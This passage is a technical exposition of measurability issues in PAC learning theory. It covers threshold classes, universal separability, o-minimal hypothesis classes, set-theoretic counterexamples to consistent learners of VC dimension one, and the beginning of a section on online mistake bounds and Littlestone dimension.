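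Without such a rule, even two hypotheses can cause a problem, as Krapp and Wirth show with an example. The same can happen with two thresholds. Suppose H contains only h_3 and h_7, levels are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the true cut-off is 7. If no sampled level lies above 3 and up to 7, both thresholds fit. Suppose the learner then returns h_3 if the first sampled level belongs to some non-measurable subset of [0, 3], and h_7 otherwise. This learner is consistent, but the probability that it returns h_3, which has true error 0.4, is undefined.

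Nobody would program such a learner, and a small change to the definition removes the problem. Krapp and Wirth, following Blumer and colleagues, require only that the set of samples on which the learner succeeds contain a measurable subset of probability at least 1 − δ. In the example, the samples with at least one level in (3, 7] form such a subset, and with six patients its probability is 0.953. More generally, a consistent learner succeeds on every sample outside the bad event. If the bad event is measurable and has probability at most δ, its complement is the required subset, so we don't have to check separately that the learner's output is measurable.

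### Why an uncountable union can fail

The measurable sets form a σ-algebra, a collection closed under complements and countable unions. It cannot in general be closed under uncountable unions. If it were, every set would be measurable, because every set is the union of its points and single points are measurable.

A standard construction produces a set that is not measurable. Put two numbers from the interval [0, 1) in the same group if their difference is rational, and let V contain exactly one number from each group. Now shift V by every rational number in [0, 1), wrapping around at 1. The shifted copies don't overlap, there are countably many of them, and together they fill the interval. If V had a probability under the uniform distribution, each copy would have the same probability. These probabilities would add up to either 0 or infinity, but they have to add up to 1.

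The interval proof for thresholds avoids the measurability problem because it only uses the probability that the sample misses a fixed interval, which is a measurable event. The proof for stumps does the same with 4k fixed sets. Uniform convergence and the growth-function proof involve a supremum or union over the whole class, so they require a further measurability condition.

### Rational cut-offs are enough

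For thresholds, a countable subset of the class determines the supremum. Take any real t and rational numbers t_1 > t_2 > … that decrease to t. A level x ≤ t is at most t_n for every n, and a level x > t is above t_n for all large enough n. So for every x, h_{t_n}(x) equals h_t(x) once n is large enough.

A sample contains only m levels, so some n is large enough for all of them, and from then on h_{t_n} and h_t have the same sample error. Their true errors may never be equal, but they converge. The two thresholds disagree only on (t, t_n], and these intervals shrink to the empty set, so by countable additivity their probabilities tend to 0. It follows that

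sup_{t real} |L_S(h_t) − L_D(h_t)| = sup_{t rational} |L_S(h_t) − L_D(h_t)|.

The right-hand side exceeds c exactly when the gap exceeds c for at least one rational t. This event is a countable union of measurable events, so the supremum is measurable. The realizable bad event is measurable by the same argument, since if h_t fits the sample and has true error above ε, so does h_{t_n} for large n.

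The rational numbers have to approach t from above. If they approached from below, every h_{t_n} would label a patient at exactly t as healthy, while h_t labels that patient ill. With the convention x < t, they would have to approach from below.

Countability ensures that the bad event has a probability, but proving that this probability is small still requires nested events or a count of labellings.

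Measurability is also easy to check for the learner that returns the largest positive level t̂. For c ≥ 0, t̂ is at most c exactly when every sampled patient has a level of at most c or is healthy, which is a finite intersection of measurable events. The learner's true error is F(t) − F(t̂), where F(s) is again the probability of a level of at most s. F never decreases, so for any a, the numbers s with F(s) ≤ a form a half-line, the whole line or the empty set. F is therefore measurable, and so is the error as a function of the sample.

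With noisy labels, the true error is the sum of the false-alarm rate, which is nondecreasing in the cut-off, and the miss rate, which is nonincreasing. Monotone functions are measurable, so the true error is a measurable function of the cut-off. ERM with a fixed rule for ties chooses among at most m + 1 cut-offs by finitely many comparisons, so its output is also measurable.

### The same checks in Lean

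The Lean proof by Tassarotti and colleagues contains the same checks, which they describe as often long but mostly routine. In one lemma, they prove that the true error is a measurable function of the cut-off. They write the error as a difference between the probabilities of two intervals that start at 0, as above. The last step relies on monotone functions being measurable, a fact that Lean's mathematical library did not yet contain.

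Another lemma states that the learner is measurable for a fixed number of examples. The learner takes a maximum, the maximum is continuous, and continuous functions are measurable with respect to the Borel sets. This argument depends on the σ-algebra used on lists of m levels, and there are two natural choices: the Borel sets of m-dimensional space, and the σ-algebra generated by boxes whose sides are measurable sets of levels. They coincide here because the topology of the real line has a countable basis, meaning that countably many intervals generate all its open sets. For general spaces they can differ. Lean selects a σ-algebra automatically from an object's type, so the proof has to settle which one it uses.

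Choosing a σ-algebra for the learner's output is harder. Textbooks have the learner return a function, so a random output requires a σ-algebra on a set of functions. That σ-algebra should make evaluation measurable, meaning that h(x) is a measurable function of the pair (h, x). No general construction achieves this for the set of all functions between two spaces. Tassarotti and colleagues point out that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention the requirement, but that examples seldom show how to build the σ-algebra.

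Thresholds avoid the measurability problem because a single number determines each of them. The Lean learner returns this number, the cut-off t̂, and the cut-offs have their usual Borel σ-algebra. Evaluation is measurable because the pairs (t, x) with x ≤ t form a closed half-plane. The training sample is likewise a vector of fixed length, because measure theory texts seldom discuss σ-algebras on lists of varying length.

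### Conditions for other classes

The argument with rational cut-offs works for any class H with a countable subset H_0 such that every h in H is the pointwise limit of a sequence h_1, h_2, … from H_0, meaning that for each x, h_n(x) = h(x) for all large enough n. Such a class is called universally separable. Dudley introduced the condition in 1978 to avoid measurability problems. Half-spaces and rectangles satisfy it. Stumps do too, if H_0 consists of the stumps with rational cuts in all 2k families.

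Blumer and colleagues' theorem uses a weaker condition, which they credit to Shai Ben-David. A class is well behaved if two events are measurable for every Borel target, every distribution, every ε and every m. One is the event that some hypothesis with true error above ε fits the sample. The other is the two-sample event from the growth-function proof, restricted to such hypotheses. Universal separability implies that both events are measurable.

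The converse fails. Blumer and colleagues mention the functions that are 1 at exactly one point of [0, 1]. If a sequence of them converges to the function that is 1 at w, its members must eventually be 1 at w, and so must equal that function. H_0 would then have to contain the whole class, which is uncountable. The class is still well behaved. Krapp and Wirth study a close relative, the functions that are 0 at exactly one point. When all hypotheses have the same true error, whether the gap reaches a given size depends only on the labels and on which sampled points coincide. There are finitely many conditions of the form x_i = x_j, and each defines a measurable set. Their proof takes more than a page, even for this simple class.

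Two further conditions concern the parameters of a class rather than limits of its members. Both use analytic sets, or Suslin sets. A subset of n-dimensional space is analytic if it is the projection of a Borel set in n + 1 dimensions. David Pollard's permissibility condition requires that the parameters form an analytic subset of a compact metric space and that h_w(x) be jointly measurable in the parameter w and the instance x. Dudley's image admissible Suslin condition also requires joint measurability, but the parameters may come from any space with the measurable structure of an analytic set. The two conditions are equivalent in most applications.

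Neither approach includes the other. The class of indicator functions of single points is permissible, with the point as parameter, but not universally separable. Conversely, the class of thresholds whose cut-off is rational or belongs to a fixed non-analytic set A is universally separable, because the rational thresholds are a countable subclass that approximates the rest pointwise. But if this class had a jointly measurable parametrization of the kind Pollard or Dudley require, the cut-off would be a measurable function of the parameter, and the set of cut-offs would be analytic, which it is not. The class of all thresholds satisfies all these conditions.

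### The agnostic theorem

Blumer and colleagues' two events assume that a target function produces the labels. For noisy labels, Krapp and Wirth replace them with two functions:

U(S) = sup_h |L_D(h) − L_S(h)| and V(S, T) = sup_h |L_T(h) − L_S(h)|,

where S and T are independent samples of size m. They call a class well behaved if every hypothesis is measurable and both functions are measurable for all sufficiently large m. The proof needs this because symmetrization bounds the average of U by the average of V. For thresholds, the argument with rational cut-offs covers V too, since one n is large enough for both samples.

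For well-behaved classes, Krapp and Wirth prove the equivalence between finite VC dimension and learnability described earlier, and they extend the part about ERM to learners that only nearly minimize the sample error. Only the step from finite VC dimension to uniform convergence requires both U and V to be measurable. The coin-tossing argument for the other direction uses distributions on finite sets, so it requires only that each hypothesis be measurable. If only distributions with finite support are allowed, the equivalence holds even for classes that are not well behaved, because such distributions can be extended to every subset.

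The theorem is qualitative. Its proof uses Markov's inequality to get from the average to the guarantee, which puts δ² in the denominator of the sample size. For thresholds and a deviation of 0.05, the resulting bound is about 16.4 million patients, compared with 3,506 from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality.

The requirements that Krapp and Wirth call minimal are minimal for the proof, not for learnability. Their paper gives a class of VC dimension 1 that is learnable for a particular distribution even though it is not well behaved for that distribution. It leaves open whether a class of measurable hypotheses with finite VC dimension can fail to be learnable in their agnostic model.

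### Classes definable in an o-minimal structure

Checking U and V separately for every class would be tedious, so Krapp and Wirth look for a large family of classes that all pass. They take it from model theory, the branch of logic that studies which sets formulas can define. The real numbers with addition, multiplication, order and perhaps further functions, such as the exponential, form a structure. A set is definable in the structure if some formula in its language describes the set, possibly with real constants. The structure is o-minimal if every definable subset of the line is a finite union of points and open intervals. Alex Wilkie proved that the real numbers with the exponential function are o-minimal. Adding the sine function destroys o-minimality, because its zeros are infinitely many isolated points.

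A formula with parameters w defines a hypothesis class, with one hypothesis for each value of w. For example, the formula x ≤ w defines the thresholds. Michael Laskowski showed in 1992 that every class defined this way in an o-minimal structure has finite VC dimension. With a single parameter, the reason resembles the one for thresholds. As w moves along the line, the label of any point x changes at no more than N values of w, where N is the same for all x. For m instances, these values divide the line into at most mN + 1 intervals and mN points, so there are at most 2mN + 1 labellings. The sine class from earlier has no such N.

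O-minimality also helps with measurability, because every definable set splits into finitely many cells, which are pieces bounded by graphs of continuous functions, and cells are Borel sets. The language includes "there is a w such that", so the event that V reaches a given value is definable, and V is therefore measurable. U is harder because it involves true errors, and the distribution D need not be definable. For U, Krapp and Wirth use Pollard's method and assume that the distribution of m examples is complete for every m, meaning that every subset of a set of probability 0 is measurable.

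If there are uncountably many possible examples, this assumption requires every set of examples to be measurable. Some example z must have probability 0. For any set A of examples, the pairs whose first member is z and whose second belongs to A lie inside a set of probability 0, so by completeness they form a measurable set, which is possible only if A is measurable. Under the continuum hypothesis, which says that every uncountable set of real numbers is as large as the whole line, only distributions concentrated on a countable set allow every set to be measurable. Krapp and Wirth note that the assumption fails for uniformly distributed instances with the usual Borel sets, and suggest restating the definitions with completed distributions.

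These classes include many neural networks. In Krapp and Wirth's example, the formula describes a network with sigmoid activations and a final threshold, and the parameters are its weights. The activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by 0, is definable too. Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure*, extend the list to convolutional networks, graph networks and transformers with a fixed sequence length. For each fixed architecture, they state uniform convergence for every Borel distribution, with a sample size of order (K + ln(1/δ))/ε² and no limit on the size of the weights. They do not compute the constant K, which depends on the architecture. They conclude that finite sample complexity is too coarse to distinguish between standard architectures.

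### Measurable after completion

Gupta shows that the bad event does not have to be a Borel set. A set is measurable after completion if it lies between two measurable sets of the same probability, and it then has that probability. Measurability after completion is enough for the double-sample proof, which only averages the indicator of the bad event (1 if it occurs, 0 if not).

Gupta's condition for this is a jointly measurable parametrization. The instances come from a Polish space, such as the real line or k-dimensional space, and the parameters come from a space with the same measurable structure as a Borel subset of a Polish space. For a fixed measurable target, the triples (w, S, T) for which the sample error of h_w on T exceeds its sample error on S by at least ε/2 form a Borel set, because the difference between the two errors is a finite sum of measurable functions of the triple.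 The bad event is the set of pairs (S, T) for which at least one such w exists, so it is the projection of this Borel set onto the pairs (S, T).

Projections of Borel sets need not be Borel. Henri Lebesgue assumed in 1905 that they are, and Mikhail Suslin found the mistake about a decade later. These projections are still analytic by definition, and analytic sets are measurable under the completion of every Borel distribution. One proof uses Choquet's capacitability theorem, which approximates an analytic set by simpler sets with an error of arbitrarily small probability.

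Gupta also gives a class whose bad event is not Borel. Let A be an analytic set of real numbers that is not Borel, and let H contain the zero function and, for each a in A, the function that is 1 only at a. Take two samples of one instance each, x and then y, with the zero function as target and ε = 1. A hypothesis is right on x and wrong on y exactly when it is 1 at y and y ≠ x, so the bad event is the set of pairs with y in A and x ≠ y. If this event were Borel, then for any fixed x outside A, the set of y values in it would also be Borel, but that set is A. The class is permissible, so permissibility too guarantees measurability only after completion.

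The difference matters in a formal proof because Lean has separate predicates for measurable sets and for sets that are measurable after completion, and whoever writes the proof has to pick one. *The Measurability Layer*, from Formal Learning Theory Kernel, documents Gupta's Lean library and links these findings to the formalization.

Gupta's theorem covers measurable targets and one-sided gaps, which the realizable proof uses. The same reasoning extends to Krapp and Wirth's function U. The true error of h_w is a measurable function of w, so the pairs (w, S) with a gap above ε form a Borel set, and the samples on which U exceeds ε are the projection of that set. With completed distributions, their o-minimal theorem then holds for every Borel distribution. The argument also appears to answer another of their open questions, by showing that no formula with one parameter, built from arithmetic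 and order, can define a class of subsets of the line that is not learnable.

A stump is specified by a feature j, a direction and a cut t, so the parameter space is 2k copies of the real line. On each copy, the pairs (t, x) with x_j ≤ t form a closed set, so evaluation is jointly measurable. Gupta's theorem applies, but the proof for stumps doesn't need it, because considering only rational cuts is enough to show that the bad event is Borel.

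The theorem becomes useful when we extend stumps slightly. Suppose a laboratory records a failed test by entering a code w as the value of feature x_j, and the scientist has to learn w from the data. Her rule gives patients with x_j = w a fixed label and applies a stump to everyone else. Rational values no longer suffice, for the same reason as with functions that are 1 at a single point. But the pairs (w, x) with x_j = w form a closed set, and Gupta proves that joint measurability is preserved under "patching", where one class of rules decides which of two others to apply to each instance. The bad event for the extended class is therefore measurable after completion. Using one stump to choose between two others gives decision trees of depth two, and repeating the step gives trees of any fixed depth.

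## Classes that look like thresholds but defeat a consistent learner

Thresholds pass the measurability checks because every real cut-off is the limit of a sequence of rational ones. If we define thresholds the same way but order the real numbers differently, the checks can fail. The VC dimension is still 1, but a consistent learner can then misclassify almost every patient, however many it trains on.

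### Reordering the interval

We scale the protein levels to lie between 0 and 1 and write x ≺ y if x comes before y in the new order. This order must be a well-ordering, meaning that every nonempty set of levels has a first member. The usual order is not a well-ordering, because the set of levels above 0 has no smallest member. The axiom of choice implies that [0, 1] has a well-ordering, but it gives no rule for comparing two levels.

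We also want each level to have only countably many predecessors, which the continuum hypothesis makes possible. Take any well-ordering of [0, 1]. If some level has uncountably many predecessors, let r be the first such level. By the continuum hypothesis, the set of levels before r is as large as [0, 1], so we can match the two sets one to one. Each level before r has only countably many predecessors, so carrying their order across the matching gives a well-ordering of [0, 1] in which every level has only countably many predecessors.

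For any sequence of levels y_1, y_2, …, some level comes after every y_i in this order. This is because the levels at or before at least one y_i form a countable set, while the interval is uncountable.

Thresholds for the new order look just like the usual ones:

g_y(x) = 1 if x = y or x ≺ y, and g_y(x) = 0 otherwise.

If x ≺ y, any g that labels y as 1 also labels x as 1, so the class shatters no pair and has VC dimension 1. It produces at most m + 1 labellings of m patients. Each g_y labels only countably many levels as 1, so each is measurable.

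Now draw levels from the uniform distribution, and suppose everyone is healthy. Countable sets have probability 0, so every g_y has true error 0. But for any sample, let y be the sampled level that comes last in the new order. Then g_y labels every sampled patient ill, so its sample error is 1. With the usual order, a sample of 738 patients is enough to keep the gap between sample error and true error below 0.05 for every threshold, with probability 0.95. With the new order, the largest gap is 1 for every sample, however large. Pestov (2011), in *PAC learnability versus VC dimension*, credits this example to a 1980 paper by Durst and Dudley.

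### One more hypothesis

Uniform convergence fails in this example, but this causes no error when the labels are perfect. If the target is some g_y, every other g_z differs from it on countably many levels, so any output has error 0 under the uniform distribution.

Noisy labels can already make ERM choose a poor cut-off. Suppose 40 percent of patients are healthy and share a single level a, which is not the first in the new order. The other 60 percent are ill, with levels spread evenly. A cut-off before a misclassifies the 60 percent who are ill, and any other cut-off misclassifies everyone. With probability 1, all the ill patients in the sample have levels that come after a. If they are the majority of the sample, ERM chooses a cut-off that labels the whole sample ill. That cut-off has a true error of 1, while a cut-off before a has a true error of 0.6.

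Blumer and colleagues made a consistent learner fail by adding one hypothesis. In their version, each hypothesis assigns 1 to a final stretch of the order, and the target is 0 everywhere. In the mirror image, which is closer to the blood test, H contains every g_y and the two constant functions, 0 and 1. Of any two sets that these functions label 1, one contains the other, so the VC dimension is still 1.

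The learner follows the rule from the interval proof, but "largest" now refers to the new order. It returns g_s, where s is the last sampled level with label 1, or the zero function if nobody in the sample is ill. The learner is consistent because every ill patient in the sample is at or before s. No healthy patient can come before s, since every hypothesis that labels s as 1 also labels all earlier levels 1.

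Suppose everyone is ill. For every sample, of any size, the learner returns g_s, which assigns the label 1 to only countably many levels, so its true error under the uniform distribution is 1. With the usual order, the same rule needs only 59 patients at ε = δ = 0.05.

Ben-David gives the example with segments that stop just before s. The learner in that example mislabels the patient at s, so it is not consistent as printed. Including the endpoint s in each segment makes it consistent.

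The interval proof fails for this target because it needs a single set of probability at least ε that lies inside every bad error region. The error region of g_s consists of the levels after s and always has probability 1. These regions shrink as s moves up the order, and no level lies in all of them. For ordinary thresholds, a sequence of bad cut-offs approaches the edge of the bad set, so by countable additivity the common part of the regions has probability at least ε. In the new order, no sequence of levels reaches the top, so countable additivity does not help.

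The all-ill function is the only target with this problem. If the target is g_y, only countably many cut-offs come before y, so a sequence of bad cut-offs does reach the edge. If any hypotheses above g_y are bad, there is a first bad one, and its error region lies inside that of every later one. For the zero function, this second argument is enough. For every target except the all-ill function, every consistent learner meets the guarantee with 72 patients, whatever the distribution.

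### Two orders of integration

The growth-function proof fails for the all-ill target, even though the class produces few enough labellings for it to apply. Ben-David shows why, using a sample S of one patient, at level x, and a second sample T of one patient, at level y. The proof uses the probability that some bad hypothesis is right about x and wrong about y. When everyone is ill, such a hypothesis exists exactly when x ≺ y.

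For each fixed y, only countably many values of x come before it, so the probability that x ≺ y is 0, and the average over y is 0. For each fixed x, all but countably many values of y come after it, so the probability is 1, and the average over x is 1. By Fubini's theorem, these averages would be equal if the set of pairs with x ≺ y were measurable. The set is therefore not measurable, and the event x ≺ y has no probability.

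The contradiction gets worse with larger samples. The first step of the growth-function proof fixes S and draws T. The members of T then come after all of S with probability 1, so the two-sample event has probability 1. The second step fixes all the examples and divides them between S and T by coin tosses. With 625 patients in each sample and ε = 0.05, the event then has probability at most 0.025. Each calculation is correct for the examples it holds fixed, but it is a mistake to treat both results as the probability of one event.

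If two people each drew a level at random and saw only their own, each would be certain that the other's came later. In 1986 Chris Freiling used a similar thought experiment, with darts thrown at the real line, to argue against the continuum hypothesis. Others reject his argument, but Pestov also considers the hypothesis unnatural in a probabilistic setting.

The compression argument fails at the same point. The learner's output depends on one kept example, the ill patient who comes last. Suppose this is patient 17, at level s. Then all the other patients must be at or before s, which has probability 0 for any fixed s. Averaging over s would give probability 0 that patient 17 comes last. The same reasoning applies to every other patient, yet someone comes last in every sample. The averaging is invalid because the event that a given patient comes last is not measurable. The union bound is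 still valid, since it covers only m events.

### All classes of VC dimension 1

Reordered thresholds fit the tree order that Ben-David used for sample compression. Given a fixed hypothesis f, a point x comes before y in this order if every hypothesis that disagrees with f at y also disagrees with f at x. We leave out points on which all hypotheses agree, and treat two points as one if every hypothesis gives both the same label. Ben-David proves that a class has VC dimension at most 1 exactly when there is a tree order in which the points where each hypothesis disagrees with f form an initial segment, meaning a stretch of one branch starting from the bottom.

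Suppose some h disagrees with f at both y and z, and neither point comes before the other. Then one hypothesis disagrees with f at y but not z, and another at z but not y. Together with f and h, they give all four labellings of the pair, so the VC dimension is at least 2. So if the dimension is at most 1, the points where each hypothesis disagrees with f form a chain. By the definition of the order, this chain includes every point that comes before any of its members.

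Conversely, if all disagreement sets are initial segments of this kind, the class shatters no pair. Shattering a pair would require a hypothesis that disagrees with f at both points, so one point would come before the other. It would also require a hypothesis that disagrees with f at only the later point, but any hypothesis that disagrees there also disagrees at the earlier one.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Vapnik-Chervonenkis class*, by Dudley and Einmahl, attributes an earlier version to a 1985 paper by Dudley. It covers maximal classes, which are those that cannot gain a set without increasing their VC dimension. Every class lies inside a maximal class of the same dimension. No such structure was known for dimensions above 1 when the entry was written in 1996.

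The theorem does not distinguish ordinary thresholds from the reordered ones. The two classes differ in whether sequences can reach every edge of the order, which VC dimension does not measure because it depends only on finite sets of points.

### A better learner for the same class

H does not have uniform convergence, and one consistent learner fails on it. But H is unlearnable only if every learner fails, and Pestov points out that a small change to this one makes it succeed. The changed learner returns the all-ill function if every sampled patient is ill, and otherwise returns the first hypothesis in the chain that fits the sample.

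When everyone is ill, this learner makes no errors. For every other target, the interval argument applies because the learner is consistent. So 72 patients are enough for H.

Pestov's own proof is less specific to this class. For any fixed target, the learner's possible outputs form a countable family, because they all come at or before the target in the learner's list. A countable family of finite VC dimension has no measurability problems, so sample errors converge uniformly over it, at a rate that does not depend on the target. This is enough to prove that the learner succeeds, because its output always belongs to that family.

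This idea leads to a general theorem under Martin's Axiom, an additional axiom of set theory. The continuum hypothesis implies Martin's Axiom, but the axiom can also hold when the continuum hypothesis is false. Pestov uses one consequence of the axiom, which concerns null sets (sets that lie inside a Borel set of probability 0). Countable unions of null sets are always null, and Martin's Axiom extends this to any union of fewer null sets than there are real numbers.

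The learner goes through a well-ordered list of the class, in which each hypothesis has fewer predecessors than there are real numbers, and returns the first hypothesis that fits the sample. Its output is therefore the target or one of the target's predecessors. Under Martin's Axiom, uniform convergence holds over these hypotheses at the same rate as over countable classes of the same VC dimension. Pestov concludes that, under this axiom, a class of measurable hypotheses is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, without any measurability condition on the class as a whole.

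The learner for the weighted Occam bound also returned the first consistent hypothesis on a list, but its sample size depended on the target's place in the list. Finite VC dimension removes that dependence. Pestov acknowledges that other consistent learners may fail, and that the theorem's proof only shows that a suitable list exists, so nobody can run the learner.

Consistent learners can also fail for reasons unrelated to measurability, as they did for Kulkarni's class of functions that are 1 either everywhere or at only finitely many points. *PAC learnability under non-atomic measures* (Pestov, 2011) considers a similar class, made up of the sets that contain only finitely many levels and the sets that omit only finitely many. This class satisfies one of the standard measurability conditions and is learnable for distributions without atoms, but its VC dimension is infinite.

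To explain such cases, Pestov redefines shattering to use uncountable sets of levels instead of single levels. Under this definition, the class of finite sets and their complements has dimension 1. Under Martin's Axiom, a class of Borel sets is learnable for all distributions without atoms exactly when this dimension is finite.

### A failing learner without extra axioms

The reordered thresholds depend on the continuum hypothesis, which ZFC, the standard axioms for mathematics, neither proves nor refutes. They therefore left open the possibility that finite VC dimension is enough for every consistent learner in some versions of set theory. Pestov asked in 2011 whether ZFC alone yields a counterexample. Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues constructed one in *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (August 2026). They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to write first drafts of proofs, which they then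 revised.

The new construction cannot rely on countable sets. To make the learner fail, it requires a family of small sets such that every finite sample lies inside one of them. *Cofinal families of finite VC-dimension* (Ben-Neria, Kaplan and Peterzil, 2025) proves a theorem which implies that countable subsets of [0, 1] can form such a family with VC dimension 1 only if the continuum hypothesis holds, meaning that the real line has the smallest uncountable size. If the real line has the second-smallest uncountable size, the dimension must be at least 2, and each further step up in size raises this minimum by 1.

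Campos and colleagues use null sets instead. Let κ be the smallest number of null sets, under the uniform distribution, whose union is not null. κ is uncountable, and it is at most the size of the real line because the interval is the union of its single points, each of which is null. ZFC does not determine its exact value.

Let A_0, A_1, … be a well-ordered list of κ null sets whose union is not null, arranged so that each position has fewer than κ predecessors. The list continues beyond the whole-numbered positions. We construct a set C_α for each position α in order. A_α and the sets already constructed are fewer than κ null sets, so their union is null, and we let C_α be a Borel set of probability 0 that contains this union. Each C_α therefore contains all the earlier ones. The union Y of all the sets C_α is not null because it contains every A_α.

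Even if the set Y is not measurable, it has an outer probability c, which is the smallest probability of any Borel set that contains it. Since Y is not null, c is positive. Choose a Borel set G that contains Y and has probability c, and let D be the uniform distribution on G. Under D, every Borel set that contains Y has probability 1, so Y has outer probability 1, even though it is the union of the increasing chain of sets C_α, each of which still has probability 0.

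The hypothesis class contains the empty set, every C_α and the whole interval, where each set stands for the function that labels its members 1. The sets form a chain, so the VC dimension is 1. The learner looks at the positive examples in the sample:

- If there are none, it returns the empty set.
- If they all lie in Y, it returns the first C_α that contains them.
- If at least one lies outside Y, it returns the whole interval.

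This learner is consistent. If the target is C_β, the positive examples lie in C_β, so the learner's set is at or before C_β in the chain and contains no negative example. If the target is the whole interval, there are no negative examples to get wrong.

Suppose everyone is ill and levels follow D. If all m sampled levels lie in Y, the learner returns a set of probability 0, so its error is 1. Otherwise it returns the whole interval, so its error is 0.

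These samples have outer probability 1 for every m. For m = 2, let B be any Borel set of pairs that contains all pairs of levels from Y. For each x in Y, the levels y with (x, y) in B include all of Y, so they have probability 1. By Tonelli's theorem, the set of all x for which those levels have probability 1 is Borel. It contains Y, so it has probability 1, and therefore B does too. The same argument extends the result from any m to m + 1.

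Campos and colleagues define PAC learning by requiring that the set of samples on which the learner fails have outer probability at most δ. This is equivalent to Krapp and Wirth's requirement that the set of samples on which it succeeds contain a measurable set of probability at least 1 − δ. The learner here violates both requirements at every sample size.

This failure is weaker than the one under the continuum hypothesis, where the learner had error 1 on every sample. If Y is not measurable, the set of samples on which the learner succeeds can also have outer probability 1. The theorem then rules out a guarantee but doesn't establish how often the learner fails. Pestov's definition also requires a learner's error to be a measurable function of the sample, which excludes this learner if Y is not measurable. His question may still be open in that stricter sense.

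Campos and colleagues note that they have not shown their class to be unlearnable. Pestov's change, which has the learner return the whole interval whenever every label is 1, works here too. If the target is C_β, fewer than κ sets come before it. For any distribution, the probability of the union of such a short chain is the limit of the probabilities of its members, just as for a sequence. The interval argument therefore applies, and 72 examples are enough. The harder remaining question is whether ZFC alone guarantees a successful learner for every class of Borel sets with finite VC dimension. Pestov's theorem guarantees one, but it assumes Martin's Axiom.

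### Whether such classes arise in practice

Blumer and colleagues expected virtually every class used in machine learning to be well behaved, and Pestov considers the same view arguable for theory as well as applications. Dudley and Einmahl are slightly more cautious and refer to the classes that usually arise in applications.

Fubini's theorem supports this view. Suppose a formula or program compared levels so that the pairs with x ≺ y formed a measurable set, and suppose that, for some distribution without atoms, the levels before any given level had probability 0. Then for two independent draws x and y, x ≺ y and y ≺ x would each have probability 0. But one of them must hold unless the draws are equal, which also has probability 0. So no measurable order can produce the Durst–Dudley example, with or without the continuum hypothesis. The joint measurability condition that Gupta uses excludes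 these classes for the same reason.

The example also no longer works when we round the data. If levels are stored in 64 bits, any order on them is a finite list, so the interval proof works for thresholds along that list. Then 72 patients are enough for every consistent learner, even when everyone is ill.

The counterexamples therefore do not affect someone fitting a cut-off to blood tests, but they do affect how the general theorem must be stated. Without some measurability condition on the class as a whole, it is false in ZFC that every consistent learner succeeds on a class of finite VC dimension, even if every hypothesis is a Borel set.

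## Finite-class guarantees that thresholds do not inherit: online, private, PAC-Bayes and computable learning

In PAC learning, 72 patients are enough whether the scientist chooses among 101 cut-offs or among all real numbers. This relies on the PAC assumptions that patients are independent draws from one distribution and that the learner can be any function of their data. If an adversary chooses the patients, or if the learner has to protect their privacy, finite classes still have a guarantee that grows with log |H|, but real-valued thresholds have none. PAC-Bayes bounds cannot be used to explain why thresholds are learnable, even though they seem well suited to continuous classes. If the learner has to be a computer program, thresholds remain learnable with some care, but some other classes of VC dimension 1 do not.

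### Mistakes against an adversary

In online learning, patients arrive one at a time, and the learner predicts each patient's label before seeing the true one. There is no distribution, and an adversary may choose each patient after seeing the learner's earlier predictions. In the realizable case, some hypothesis in H must agree with every label. The goal is a limit on total mistakes that holds for every sequence of patients.

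For a finite class, the halving algorithm achieves this goal. It keeps a list of the hypotheses that agree with all labels so far and predicts by majority vote among them. When the vote is wrong, at least half of the listed hypotheses were wrong and are removed. After M mistakes, at most |H|/2^M hypotheses remain. The correct hypothesis is always one of them, so the algorithm makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, which is 10 for a class of 1,024 thresholds.

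An adversary can force all ten mistakes. Suppose levels and cut-offs are whole numbers from 1 to 1,024. The adversary first presents a patient at level 513. The 512 cut-offs from 513 upwards label this patient ill, and the other 512 label the patient healthy. The adversary then announces the opposite of whatever the learner predicts. If the learner said "ill", the cut-offs from 1 to 512 remain, and the next patient has level 257. The learner makes one mistake each round and the number of remaining cut-offs halves, so after ten mistakes exactly one is left.

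If the cut-off can be any real number between 0 and 10, this halving never ends, so the adversary can force any number of mistakes. It can even continue forever and still leave a cut-off that agrees with every label. It keeps a closed interval [a, b] of possible cut-offs, presents the midpoint c, and announces the label the learner did not predict. If that label is 1, the next interval is [c, b]. If it is 0, the next interval is [a, (a + c)/2], which excludes c. Nested closed intervals always have a point in common, and a cut-off at that point agrees with every label. Randomizing the predictions helps only a little, because an adversary that tosses a coin for each label still makes the learner wrong half of the time on average.

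For a countable class, a learner can guarantee finitely many mistakes on every target. It gives each hypothesis h a weight p(h), as in the Occam bound, and predicts by weighted vote. Each mistake eliminates hypotheses holding at least half of the remaining weight, but never the target, so the learner makes at most log₂(1/p(h)) mistakes if h is the target. With the weights 6/(π²n²), it makes at most 40 mistakes when the target is the rational cut-off in place 1,000,000 on the list. No such bound exists for the real cut-offs, even one that depends on the target.

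Learning a threshold online is much easier when patients arrive at random than when an adversary chooses them. After m random patients, a learner that sets its threshold at the highest level seen in an ill patient has an average error of at most 1/(m + 1). Over 1,000 patients drawn from any one distribution, it therefore makes at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000 mistakes on average, or about 7.5. An adversary can make it wrong on all 1,000 by always placing the next patient between the highest ill and the lowest healthy level so far.

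### Littlestone dimension

We can draw the adversary's strategy as a binary tree. Each node contains an instance, and its two branches correspond to the labels 0 and 1. The Littlestone dimension of H is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every path from the root to a leaf agrees with some hypothesis in H. The dimension is infinite if such trees can be arbitrarily deep. Nick Littlestone proved in 1988 that the best possible mistake bound for a finite class equals this dimension, and *On Computable Online Learning* (2023) notes that the result extends to infinite classes if the learner need not be computable.

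An adversary can force that many mistakes by walking down the tree. The learner matches this number by predicting the label that would leave the remaining hypotheses with the larger Littlestone dimension. If the current hypotheses have dimension λ, the two labels cannot both leave a class of dimension λ, because placing the new instance above the two trees would give a tree of depth λ + 1. A wrong prediction therefore lowers the dimension by at least one.

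A set that H shatters gives a tree of this kind, with the same instance at every node of a given depth, so the Littlestone dimension is never smaller than the VC dimension. It can be much larger. A class of 1,024 thresholds and the class of all thresholds both have VC dimension 1, but the first has Littlestone dimension 10 and the second has infinite Littlestone dimension. The number of hypotheses again does not explain this gap, since the functions that are 1 at exactly one real number form an uncountable class of Littlestone dimension 1. A learner for that class can predict 0 until its first mistake, which reveals the target.

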